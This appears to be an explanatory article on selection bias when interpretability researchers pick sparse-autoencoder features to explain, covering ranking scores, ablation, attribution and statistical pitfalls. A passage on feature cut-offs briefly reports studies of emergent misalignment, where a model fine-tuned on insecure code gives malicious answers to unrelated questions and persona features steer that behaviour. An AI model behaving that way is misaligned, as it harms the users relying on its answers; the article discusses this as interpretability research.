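# Selection bias in choosing which decision-relevant features to explain

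## What decision-relevant features are and where selection enters

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They split a network's internal activity into parts, describe what each part does and test the descriptions. A language model can yield millions of parts, far more than anyone can describe, so researchers have to choose among them, often picking those that seem to matter for one of the model's decisions, such as its answer to a question. Selection bias arises when they report a finding about the chosen parts as though it held more widely, or when choosing those parts inflates the quantity they report.

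Suppose that Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, receives the prompt "What is the capital of Kenya? (A) Lima (B) Nairobi (C) Oslo (D) Hanoi. Answer:" and completes it with "B". A researcher searches a dictionary of 16,384 features for the ones that led the model to that letter. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied almost exactly this case in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using the same model, a dictionary of the same size and capital-city questions in the same format.

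### Features and dictionaries

As the model reads the question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one). The individual entries in that list, the neurons, make poor units of explanation. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They instead treated a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. In the run they studied most closely, they obtained 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

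A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its components. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. The training objective penalises both errors in the rebuilding and heavy use of features. The result is an approximate sum:

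x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x stands for the activations at one token, b for a constant offset, d₁ for the direction of feature 1 and f₁ for its strength at that token. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and many papers call its entries "latents". The dictionary for Gemma-2-2B comes from the open collection released in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). On an average token, about 41 of the dictionary's 16,384 features are active.

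### Measuring what a feature does

Ablation is the most direct test. The researcher sets one feature to zero, or to its average over many prompts, runs the rest of the model and records how much the probability of "B" changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because the method has no strength parameter to tune.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen multiple of the feature's direction to the activations and watches how the output changes. This also works on prompts where the feature was inactive. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the multiple that produces the most misaligned answers while at most 10% of answers are incoherent. An effect size obtained this way is a best case, because the multiple was chosen to maximize it.

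Attribution estimates the result of an ablation without performing it. One backward pass through the model, the same computation that training uses, gives a slope for every feature: how much the log-probability of "B" would change per unit of that feature. Multiplying the slope by the feature's strength above its average gives the attribution. A feature with strength 6, an average of 1 and a slope of 0.04 has an attribution of 0.2. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, write it as

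δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where d is the feature's direction, a the activations at a token, ā their average over many prompts and g the gradient of the loss. (The loss falls as the completion becomes more probable, hence the minus sign.) A feature therefore needs both to be unusually active and to have some grip on the output. The estimate assumes that the model responds in a straight line. Guo and colleagues found that it gave the right sign for 91 to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. For steering at five times a feature's largest observed activation, it broke down in most cases.

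An interpretability score measures how well a short description fits the texts on which a feature is active. A person or a language model reads those texts and writes a label such as "African capitals", and a rater judges the fit. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of a feature against a rubric. A label can fit the texts well without describing the feature's effect on the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines features whose most strongly activating texts were disclaimers by an AI system about itself. Steering with these features produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

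A feature is decision-relevant if it ranks high on a stated score of importance for a stated output. The label is incomplete without the score, because a feature can rank high on one score and low on another.

### Where the usual study makes a choice

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. Researchers make choices before, during and after all of these steps.

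Selection begins with the task and the prompts. For a multiple-choice task, Guo and colleagues took 58 countries and wrote two prompts for each, with randomly drawn wrong answers. After setting some aside, they had 71 prompts for selecting features and 15 for evaluating them. A feature that tracks the option letter could rank high in this format but have no effect when the model completes "The capital of Kenya is". The dictionary covers only the twelfth layer, so anything the model computes elsewhere that does not pass through that layer cannot appear on the list of features.

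Researchers then choose a score for ranking the features, which can be the difference in activation between two conditions, correlation with the answer, or attribution. Different scores produce different lists. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 features by difference in attribution with the top 100 by difference in activation, and found that the attribution list had more features that could steer a model toward or away from misaligned answers.

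The cut-off limits how much of the ranking researchers examine. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They began with 2.1 million features and kept the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after the fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of these and focused the rest of the paper on the 10 that most strongly controlled the behaviour. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the bottom 1,000 features, which the original cut-off had excluded, and found several that could realign a misaligned model.

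Filters remove features for reasons that seem routine. Some features are dead, meaning that they never fire on a large sample of text. In the three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, about 2%, 35% and 65% of features were dead, with the share rising with dictionary size. Guo and colleagues kept only features whose firing rate fell within a set interval. They sensibly fixed that interval without reference to the answers, but it still removed 98% of the dictionary before any ranking began, leaving 329 of the 16,384 features.

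Excluding a small share of features can change a reported result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) excludes features aligned with the direction along which activations vary most, which removes between 0.72 and 3.92% of the live features across the dictionaries tested. On GPT-2, this reduces the average ablation effect of the top 50 features by a factor of about seven, from 0.0966 to 0.0130 (in units of the model's prediction loss). Researchers also filter features by eye, which is harder to reconstruct afterwards. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), they often resort to picking features that "look interpretable" on manual inspection.

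Selection also enters when researchers choose which texts to show for a feature. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, and link to a larger random sample. The strongest activations of their best-known feature, the Golden Gate Bridge, are nearly all references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A reader who sees only the top texts will think the feature is narrower than it is.

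Last, researchers choose which cases to print. Templeton and colleagues say they chose the features in their opening demonstration because they were straightforward to interpret, and that these features are not representative. Guo and colleagues open with a prompt about the language people speak in Turkey. They chose this example using a rule they wrote after seeing their aggregate results. The rule admitted only cases in which selection by attribution had beaten the rival method, and one case qualified. Their paper discloses all of this, so readers can treat the example as an illustration and look elsewhere for evidence of how common such cases are.

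### Why researchers select, and when it becomes a bias

The most obvious reason for selecting features is that dictionaries are large. Someone who spends a minute on each of 16,384 features needs 273 hours, and the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has about two thousand times as many entries. Computing time is the other constraint. Ablating every feature in turn on 71 prompts takes about 1.2 million runs of the model, which is feasible for a model as small as Gemma-2-2B. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use dictionaries of two million features, and their steering test requires many sampled completions per feature, each graded by another language model, so it is feasible only for a shortlist.

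*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) describes the dictionary that SAE training produces as task-agnostic, and researchers must afterwards find the entries that bear on a given behaviour. Safety questions also tend to be narrow. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solves a general class of problems. Asking why a model gave dangerous medical advice is a question of the first kind, and most of the dictionary is irrelevant to it.

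Selection is therefore legitimate, and it becomes a bias only relative to a claim. "Ablating these ten features halves the probability of 'B' on these 71 prompts" is true or false however the researcher found the ten. But the same ten features may be misleading evidence for the much broader claim that "the features behind this model's answers are interpretable." *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that current methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. It argues for treating explanations as statistical estimates that carry uncertainty. Nobody can tell whether selection distorted such an estimate until researchers name the quantity they are estimating.

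### Three distortions

Population mismatch occurs when the picked features differ from the target population, the set of features that the claim describes. It can occur even if every measurement is correct. If the 20 features with the highest attribution for "B" all receive clear descriptions, the other 16,364 may still be much harder to describe. The error grows as the selection rule more strongly favours features that have the reported property. Templeton and colleagues guard against this error by using hand-picked features to show that interpretable features exist, and a random sample to assess how interpretable features are in general.

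A ranking score may measure something other than influence. In the Turkish example, the rival method ranked features by how their activations varied with the model's output across prompts. Ablating its top feature moved the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.353, while ablating its 23rd-ranked feature moved it to 0.403. An ablation can push activations in directions in which they never varied across the prompts, so a pattern across prompts does not in general determine the ablation's effect. A researcher who explains the top-ranked feature may be explaining one that hardly affects the answer.

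The winner's curse is the overestimate that arises because top-ranked features rank highly partly through favourable noise. Even if all 16,384 features had no effect, independent, normally distributed noise in each measurement would put the largest estimate about four standard errors above zero. If the researcher measures the effect on the same prompts that produced the ranking (circular analysis), the published figure includes this overestimate.

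Of the three problems, more prompts reduce only the winner's curse. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the noise in an average, and measuring a feature again on fresh prompts gives a result unaffected by the luck that put it at the top. More prompts don't fix a population mismatch, because they provide no information about the features the researcher left out. Randomly sampling those features would help, as would making a narrower claim. If the score measures the wrong thing, more prompts only make the wrong ranking more precise, and the remedy is to intervene on the features and observe the effects.

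Even with fresh data, the estimated gain can be wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which concerns decisions in general, constructs a case in which the analysts split their sample properly and their predictive model is accurate, yet the promised gain does not exist at all. The option they chose lies in a region where the model had little data and the wrong functional form. Picking a feature by its attribution and then steering it far beyond its normal range can fail in a similar way, because the linear estimate no longer holds there.

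## Deciding which features a claim covers

To avoid a population mismatch, a researcher has to fix the target population before rating anything and then write it into the claim.

Most studies need one of three populations of features. A claim about the dictionary, such as that a new training method gives clearer features, covers all live features and counts each once. A claim about how much people can understand of the model's work on a task covers the same features, weighted in proportion to their attribution. A claim about a single decision, such as the choice of "B" for Nairobi, covers only the features that pass a stated cut-off on a stated score for that prompt.

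### What the wording has to settle

Which features a claim about "all live features" covers depends on the text that the researcher runs through the model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B over ten million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the dictionaries, the figure was 5%. With short passages from a text collection closer to the training data, it was 1%. Researchers making a claim about live features should therefore report which text they used, how much of it, the passage length, and how many times a feature had to fire to count as live.

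Filters narrow the population further. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares SAE methods by drawing 100 features at random from each, having GPT-4o rate them and averaging the ratings. This is a sound way to estimate the mean for the pool sampled, but that pool contains only features that passed an activation threshold and a filter on the number of contexts. If the filters removed 10% of one method's dictionary and 60% of another's, the comparison would leave out a much larger share of the second method's features.

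Whether a feature counts as "interpretable" also depends on a cut-off. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people saw several texts that activated a feature and one that did not, and tried to pick out the one that did not. They succeeded 65% of the time on average across 56 features. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. A researcher could therefore report that a third of these features are interpretable using a cut-off of 80%, or six in seven using a cut-off of 30%.

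### How large the mismatch can be

The size of a population mismatch follows from a short calculation. Let I be a feature's interpretability, either a rating or simply 1 for interpretable and 0 for not. Let S be 1 if the selection rule picks the feature and 0 if it does not. Write E for an average over the whole target population and P(S) for the share of it that the rule picks. Multiplying I by S wipes out the features that the rule left behind, so

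mean among picked = E[I·S] / P(S)

The covariance of I and S is, by definition, E[I·S] − E[I]·P(S). Dividing it by P(S) gives the mean among the picked features minus E[I], which is the mean among all features:

mean among picked − mean among all = Cov(I, S) / P(S)

If a rule picks features independently of their interpretability, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however few features it picks. If picking and interpretability are related, dividing by a small P(S) magnifies even a weak relation. The covariance is the correlation r multiplied by the standard deviations of I and S, so the bias equals r · sd(I) · √((1 − P(S)) / P(S)). When a rule picks 2% of the features, the square root is 7, so the bias is 7r · sd(I).

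Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 live features, of which 4,000 are interpretable. A rule picks the 200 with the highest attribution for some output, and 160 of those are interpretable. Let I be 1 if a feature is interpretable and S be 1 if it is picked, and 0 otherwise. Then E[I·S] is 0.016 and E[I]·P(S) is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, so the covariance is 0.008. Dividing by P(S) = 0.02 gives a bias of 0.40, the difference between the 80% of picked features that are interpretable and the 40% of all features that are. The correlation between I and S is only about 0.12, which would be hard to see on a scatter plot, but it is enough to double the reported figure.

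Suppose also that the 200 picked features carry 70% of the attribution. Of the 9,800 others, 3,840 are interpretable, or 39.2%. If attribution and interpretability are unrelated within each group, the attribution-weighted figure is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 39.2%, or about 68%. This compares with 80% for the picked features alone and 40% for all 10,000 features counted equally.

| Figure | Claim it supports |
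|---|---|
| 40% | Two in five of the live features in this dictionary are interpretable. |
| 80% | Four in five of the 200 features with the highest attribution for this output are interpretable. |
| about 68% | About two thirds of the attribution for this output belongs to interpretable features. |

The weighted figure would drop to 47% if the 40 uninterpretable features among the picked 200 held half of that group's attribution. The researcher already knows the attribution of every picked feature, so they can use those values in the sum instead of assuming how the attribution is split.

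Rating a random sample of 100 of the 9,800 unpicked features is enough to estimate their mean with a standard error of about five percentage points. The figure for all features has almost the same error, but the weighted figure has an error of only about 1.5 points because the unpicked group counts for 30% of it. So 100 extra ratings are enough to report all three numbers, and a study that has already rated 200 features can usually manage that many more.

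### Human ratings of picked and random features

Few human ratings bear on how much picked features differ from the rest in practice. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, collected some for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They were looking for circuits, which are sets of features that together produce a behaviour. One circuit makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" and not "do". The other is part of a classifier that uses the model's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. They took the 30 features in each circuit with the largest estimated effect on the output, and had people rate the interpretability of these and of a uniform random sample of features from 0 to 100. They did the same for neurons.

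| Group | Mean rating, SAE features | Mean rating, neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Top 30, verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Top 30, biographies | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Both sets of picked features scored higher than the random sample, by 9.5 and 28.7 points. Anyone who rated only the biography features and reported 81.5 as typical would have overstated the dictionaries' interpretability by more than half.

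The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a less specialised group would have varied more. They do not report how many people took part, how many random features there were, or any error bars. If individual features' ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points and the random group also held 30 features, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Chance could then easily explain the gap of 9.5 points, but not the gap of 28.7.

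Besides their effect on the output, the groups differ in what their features detect. Many of the biography features detect gendered pronouns or names, which are easy to label. The agreement circuit's features detect grammar, which raters tended to overlook because they described features by topic, writing something like "text about politics" where "plural nouns" would have been correct. The gap between the two picked groups (19.2 points) is larger than the gap between the agreement group and the random one, so the task seems to matter at least as much as whether the features were picked.

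Frequency and layer may also play a part. A feature has to fire on the task's texts to enter a circuit, which favours common features. A uniform draw includes many rare ones. Depending on the dictionary, only 12 to 45% of features fired at all on a test batch of 512 tokens. The random features were also not matched to the picked ones by layer, and Paulo and colleagues found lower interpretability scores in the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B.

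The rating page may also have affected the result. It listed the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated the feature, and a feature picked for its large effect might produce a more informative list. The neuron results are some evidence against this explanation, because raters saw the same kind of page for neurons, yet picking neurons by effect moved the mean by only −2.4 and +3.4 points. A comparison of matched groups, using raters who don't know which features the rule picked, would settle whether the page had this effect.

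Nobody appears to have published a replication of this comparison. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, comes close. It tests whether a language model can find the passages on which a feature is active, given only the feature's name. Among units selected by probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) for predicting trial completion, 46% of SAE features passed, compared with 25% of neurons and 20% of random directions. On a harder version of the test, the rates fell to 25%, 7% and 4%. These figures are good evidence that SAE features outperform neurons among units that predict the outcome. They do not show how the selected SAE features compare with the rest of their own dictionary, which is the quantity used in the formula.

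### Whether influence and interpretability rise together

Other evidence makes it unsafe to treat any figure for picked features as an upper limit on the figure for the dictionary, though that evidence is less direct than it first appears. Such a limit would follow if Marks and colleagues' result held generally.

Paulo and colleagues scored features in two ways. For the fuzzing score, a language model reads a description of the feature along with texts in which some tokens are marked, and judges whether the marks fall where the feature is active. Of the automatic scores they tried, this one agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over 81 features. The intervention score concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes. The researchers steer the model with the feature, let it write up to eight tokens, and ask how much more probable a description z becomes once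 a second model has read the result:

intervention score = average log p(z | steered text) − average log p(z | ordinary text)

The reported relation between the two scores is slightly negative at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. One feature at that layer makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Researchers who used only fuzzing would classify it as uninterpretable.

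The negative correlation between the two scores does not show that influential features are harder to interpret. A strong enough push makes any feature's effect obvious, so the researchers tuned every push to shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount. The intervention score therefore measures how easy a feature's effect is to describe, regardless of its natural size. The two scores also grade different descriptions, one written from the texts that activate the feature and the other from its effects. The correlation also doesn't hold in every layer. In early layers, the intervention scores were low throughout and there was little correlation. There was also little at layer 41, for reasons Paulo and colleagues leave open. The result does show that "interpretable" is ambiguous, so a claim should specify whether the description fits the texts that activate the feature or the output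 that the feature promotes.

In a larger study, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score each SAE's interpretability, they measured how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it, then averaged the results over 100 features. For the steering score, another language model graded steered answers on whether they contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

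They then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the number in which it steers worse, divided by the total. The correlation was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. It was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. At the two least sparse settings it was slightly negative, but chance could explain those values.

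Wang, Hu and colleagues selected features by amplifying one at a time after a neutral opening phrase and measuring how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. Steering with the features that changed it most roughly doubled average steering scores, for example from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. They report that the correlation with interpretability then disappeared, at −0.069 with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. However, this correlation is not directly comparable with the first, because it relates interpretability to the percentage improvement in steering rather than to the steering score itself.

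The substitution could produce the drop by itself. Suppose SAE A is more interpretable than SAE B, and selection raises A's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and B's from 0.10 to 0.25. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but it gains less, 100% against 150%. The interpretability score was also not recomputed for the selected features and remained the average over the original 100. The paper therefore shows that more interpretable dictionaries do not gain more from selection, but it leaves open whether interpretability still goes with good steering among the selected features.

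A correlation across dictionaries also may not hold among the features within one. More interpretable dictionaries could steer better on average even if the clearest features in each dictionary steered worst. The same limit applies to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which compares methods for explaining why a language model prefers one answer to another. SAE-based methods gave more features with a usable description, but supervised methods predicted the preferences far better.

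Together, these results are weak evidence about the covariance in the formula. Marks and colleagues made the only direct measurement, on one tiny model and two tasks, and found a positive covariance. A researcher who needs the sign or size of the bias for another model and selection rule will have to measure it there.

### How much the picked features cover

The weighted figure in the worked example rested on knowing that the 200 picked features carried 70% of the attribution. That share is their coverage. Rank the features by the size of their attribution a, ignoring its sign. The coverage of the top k is then

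coverage(k) = (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|) / (sum of |a| over all features)

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, plotted this curve for each layer of Gemma-2-9B to justify ablating the top 100 features in each layer. In their tasks, the model pairs names or professions with race, gender or level of education. In most layers, the top 100 features accounted for 75 to 85% of the attribution, and doubling the number to 200 typically added only 5 to 10 percentage points. In layer 0, the first layer, the top 100 accounted for about 30%, and the curve was much flatter.

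Coverage limits how wrong an attribution-weighted claim can be, even if nobody rates the unpicked features. Let c be the coverage and p the share of the picked features' attribution that belongs to interpretable ones. The unpicked features could all be uninterpretable or all be interpretable, so the true figure lies between c·p and c·p + (1 − c). With c and p both at 80%, it lies between 64% and 84%, which many readers would find precise enough. With layer 0's coverage of 30% and the same p, the range is 24% to 94%, so readers can learn almost nothing about the layer as a whole from ratings of its top 100 features. Coverage doesn't limit the error in a claim that counts every feature equally. In the worked example, finding 160 of 200 features interpretable shows only that between 1.6% and 99.6% of the dictionary is interpretable.

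A high share of attribution is also weaker evidence than it seems. Positive and negative attributions both add to the total, even though their effects on the output partly cancel. A sum over features leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the dictionaries Marks and colleagues used, this error made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. They treat it as a separate part of the circuit because the model may be using it.

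They also measure how much of the behaviour a circuit covers. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and check how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survives, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with everything averaged out scores 0. For their case study of agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold for inclusion to keep the number of parts to annotate manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 parts, some of them error terms, and scored 0.21. It therefore accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb, though it may be easy to read.

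Good coverage by well-labelled features can still leave a decision unexplained. Shan and Mueller list five interpretable features from among those with the highest attribution when the model assigns race or gender to names, with labels such as "numerical values and references to timeframes" and "elements of code and programming syntax". They suggest that the model uses formal or technical language as a stand-in for competence, and competence as a stand-in for demographic group, but this is a guess about the features' role that the labels alone don't support.

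### A negative correlation made by the shortlist

Selection can distort averages and also the relationship between two properties. For example, a team might keep a feature if it ranks high on attribution or if its description looks clear, and then examine this shortlist to find out whether relevant features are interpretable. In this example, the dictionary holds 10,000 features, of which 10% are relevant and 10% are interpretable, and the two traits are independent.

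| | Relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 100 | 900 |
| Not interpretable | 900 | 8,100 (dropped) |

The team shortlists 1,900 features. Of the 1,000 interpretable ones, 100 (10%) are relevant. The other 900 are all relevant, because a feature that is not interpretable could enter the shortlist only by being relevant. Within the shortlist, the correlation between the two traits is −0.9. The team would conclude that relevance and interpretability exclude each other, even though they are independent in the full dictionary. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

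Few teams would write down such a rule, but many shortlists follow it because someone has combined the top features in an attribution ranking with features that a colleague found interesting. Filtering on the sum of two scores has a milder version of the same effect, since a feature that is weak on one score must be strong on the other to pass.

Selecting on only one trait does not create a correlation. If relevance and interpretability are independent in the dictionary, they remain independent among its most relevant features. A real correlation may well look weaker among those features, because they differ less in relevance. Neither of the results above is an obvious case of Berkson's paradox. Paulo and colleagues removed features that fired on fewer than 200 of ten million tokens, which is a filter that uses neither of their two scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues selected only on a measure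 of influence.

A team can correct the bias by putting the dropped features back into the count. If it recorded how many features failed both criteria, it can fill in the empty cell with that number, 8,100. Then 900 of the 9,000 uninterpretable features are relevant, which is 10%, the same rate as among the interpretable ones. If the team discarded features without checking them for both traits, it can rate a random sample of them.

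## Choosing the rule that picks the features

The score used to rank features largely determines how much the picked features differ from the rest. Researchers mostly use one of four scores. In the table, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and y is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "B". The last column gives the compute needed to score 16,384 features on 71 prompts, as in the capital-city task.

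| Rule | Score of feature i | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in activation | (mean fᵢ on texts A − mean fᵢ on texts B) / pooled standard deviation | 71 forward |
| Probe weight | cov(fᵢ, y) / var(fᵢ) | 71 forward |
| Gradient attribution | average over prompts of (change in fᵢ) × (slope of y with respect to fᵢ) | 71 forward, 71 backward |
| Measured effect | average over prompts of (y after the change − y before it) | about 1.2 million forward |

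Calculating a difference in activation or a probe weight requires only recordings of the model's activations. Attribution and measured effects also require the researcher to specify an intervention, such as ablation.

### Difference in activation

One rule ranks features by how differently they fire on texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not. Dividing the difference in mean activation by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. If the two sets of texts also differ in topic, format or word choice, features that track those differences will rank high too.

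Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens. Several earlier studies had used contrasts of this kind to find "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues compared 64-token passages of ordinary web text with passages from either worked solutions to maths problems or reasoned answers to general questions. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 features with the highest d. In their main results, the average d of those 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the features did separate the two kinds of text.

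Ma and colleagues then looked up the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. A feature that responds to reasoning should hardly react to a few stray tokens. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the candidates reacted at least weakly, with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations or more. In the main results, 23 to 66% reacted strongly, with a rise of at least 0.8. All of these figures are pushed up because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted only the strongest reaction for each feature.

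For 248 of the features that had not reacted, the language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum. Others were paraphrases of reasoning passages that activated it to less than a twentieth of its maximum. The procedure classified none of the 248 as reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

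Ma and colleagues also suggest why an SAE would produce such features. In their model, the sparsity penalty shrinks every feature strength by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose a reasoning text adds a fixed cue of size 1 to the activations, plus a varied component spread over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but each of the 100 directions is set to zero about 99.7% of the time. The calculation assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out how an SAE learns, so it shows only a possible mechanism.

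The researchers who made the original claims could object that Ma and colleagues picked new candidates by contrasting maths solutions with web text, which differ in subject as well as in reasoning. Comparing reasoned and direct answers to the same questions would remove that difference and might pick better features. They could also call the definition too strict. If a model writes "wait" when it starts to check its work, a feature for "wait" may be part of how it reasons, and Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning often go together. Finally, they could argue that ten rounds of searching for counterexamples might rule out almost any feature. Running the same search on features whose meaning nobody disputes would show how often it rejects good ones.

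The earlier studies also offered evidence from steering, which lengthened the models' reasoning and raised their confidence. Ma and colleagues answer that boosting a feature for "wait" makes a model write "wait" more often, which can change its writing style without changing how it reasons. In their own small steering test, they pushed three features in one model to twice their maximum, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Steering that strong could lower accuracy whatever the features represent.

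The insertion test is good evidence that a contrast alone does not justify calling something a "reasoning feature". It is much weaker evidence that models have no such features, and Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features.

### Correlation and probe weights

A probe weight is the slope of a regression of the output on a feature's activation. Researchers can use it to find features that predict the output across the prompts they collected. For a single feature, the correlation is this slope on another scale, and so is the difference in means when the output is yes or no.

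This rule tends to select features that track anything correlated with the output. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the prompts of a task, 63 to 82% of a typical probe weight came from differences between groups of prompts with different answers or lengths. A feature could therefore score high because it fired on longer prompts. They avoided this by comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length.

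A feature can correlate perfectly with the output in well-matched prompts without affecting it. Suppose two features always fire together with equal strength, and the model's output depends only on feature 2. Both features then predict the output perfectly, so a probe on feature 1 gives it a weight of 1, but steering with feature 1 doesn't change the output. Recordings of natural prompts can't show which feature the model uses, because a model that used feature 1, or half of each, would have produced the same recordings.

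Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let F(x) be the model's output for activations x, and let ζ be a direction perpendicular to every difference between the activations on the prompts. Pick one prompt's activations, x₁, and define

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

G equals F on every prompt, so every correlation, probe weight and difference in means is the same for both. But the effect of an edit that moves the activations by u differs between F and G by ζ · u. If u has any component outside the space that the prompts span, the researcher can choose ζ to make the edit's effect under G as large as they like, in either direction. Activation data therefore do not determine even the sign of an edit's effect, unless something else rules out functions like G.

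In that study, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the observed differences. The figure is this high partly because each group had at most 11 prompts, whose differences span at most 10 dimensions of a space with thousands. More prompts would span more of it. Still, a researcher who has the model doesn't need to infer its response from recordings, because the gradient gives the slope in every direction.

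### Gradient attribution

Attribution identifies the effect of a small version of a specified intervention. Guo and colleagues compared it with probes on 11 tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and arithmetic. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured gradients and effects on a separate 1,755, a precaution explained in the next section. Each analysis took at most about two GPU-hours per model.

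One test measured the effects of steering with the features that had the largest probe weights. The weights were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effects, while the attributions matched the effects almost exactly. The close match is less impressive than it looks because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and the steps in this test were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

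Ablation is a harder test because it removes the whole feature. Among ablations that had any effect, the probe predicted the right sign in only 17 to 35% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 91 to 97% for the gradient. The probe did worse than chance largely because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe used activations only at the last token, and in three of the four models about 30% of the selected features never fired there but still had an appreciable attribution.

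Probes on activations averaged over the whole prompt nearly eliminated these zeros. Their predicted effects still had the opposite sign from the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases, and were typically 3 to 18 times as large. So a well-designed probe would do better than the low figures for the probe suggest, though the averaged probes still predicted the effect of an ablation poorly.

Guo and colleagues also used each rule to pick a set of up to ten features per task, then ablated the whole set on prompts not used to pick the features. The sets picked by attribution had larger average effects than those picked by correlation, rank test or probe weight for every model and task. Compared with sets picked by probe weight, the advantage averaged between 0.31 and 2.14 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, depending on the model. The attribution sets also did better than sets picked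 by FDFI, the rival method from the Turkish example, in three of the four models, but on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets did better by 0.21.

They designed this comparison before running it, but after seeing their aggregate results. It also favours attribution, because attribution ranks features by their estimated effect under intervention, and the test measures that effect. The comparison shows that the estimate is accurate enough to carry over to new prompts. It doesn't test whether the picked features are easier to understand or closer to the concept the researcher has in mind.

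### The limits of a first-order estimate

The straight-line estimate gets worse as the edit grows. When Guo and colleagues steered by a feature's largest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of the features that FDFI had selected. When they steered five times as far, the share rose to 65 to 74%. Researchers who plan to make large edits should therefore use attribution only to shortlist features.

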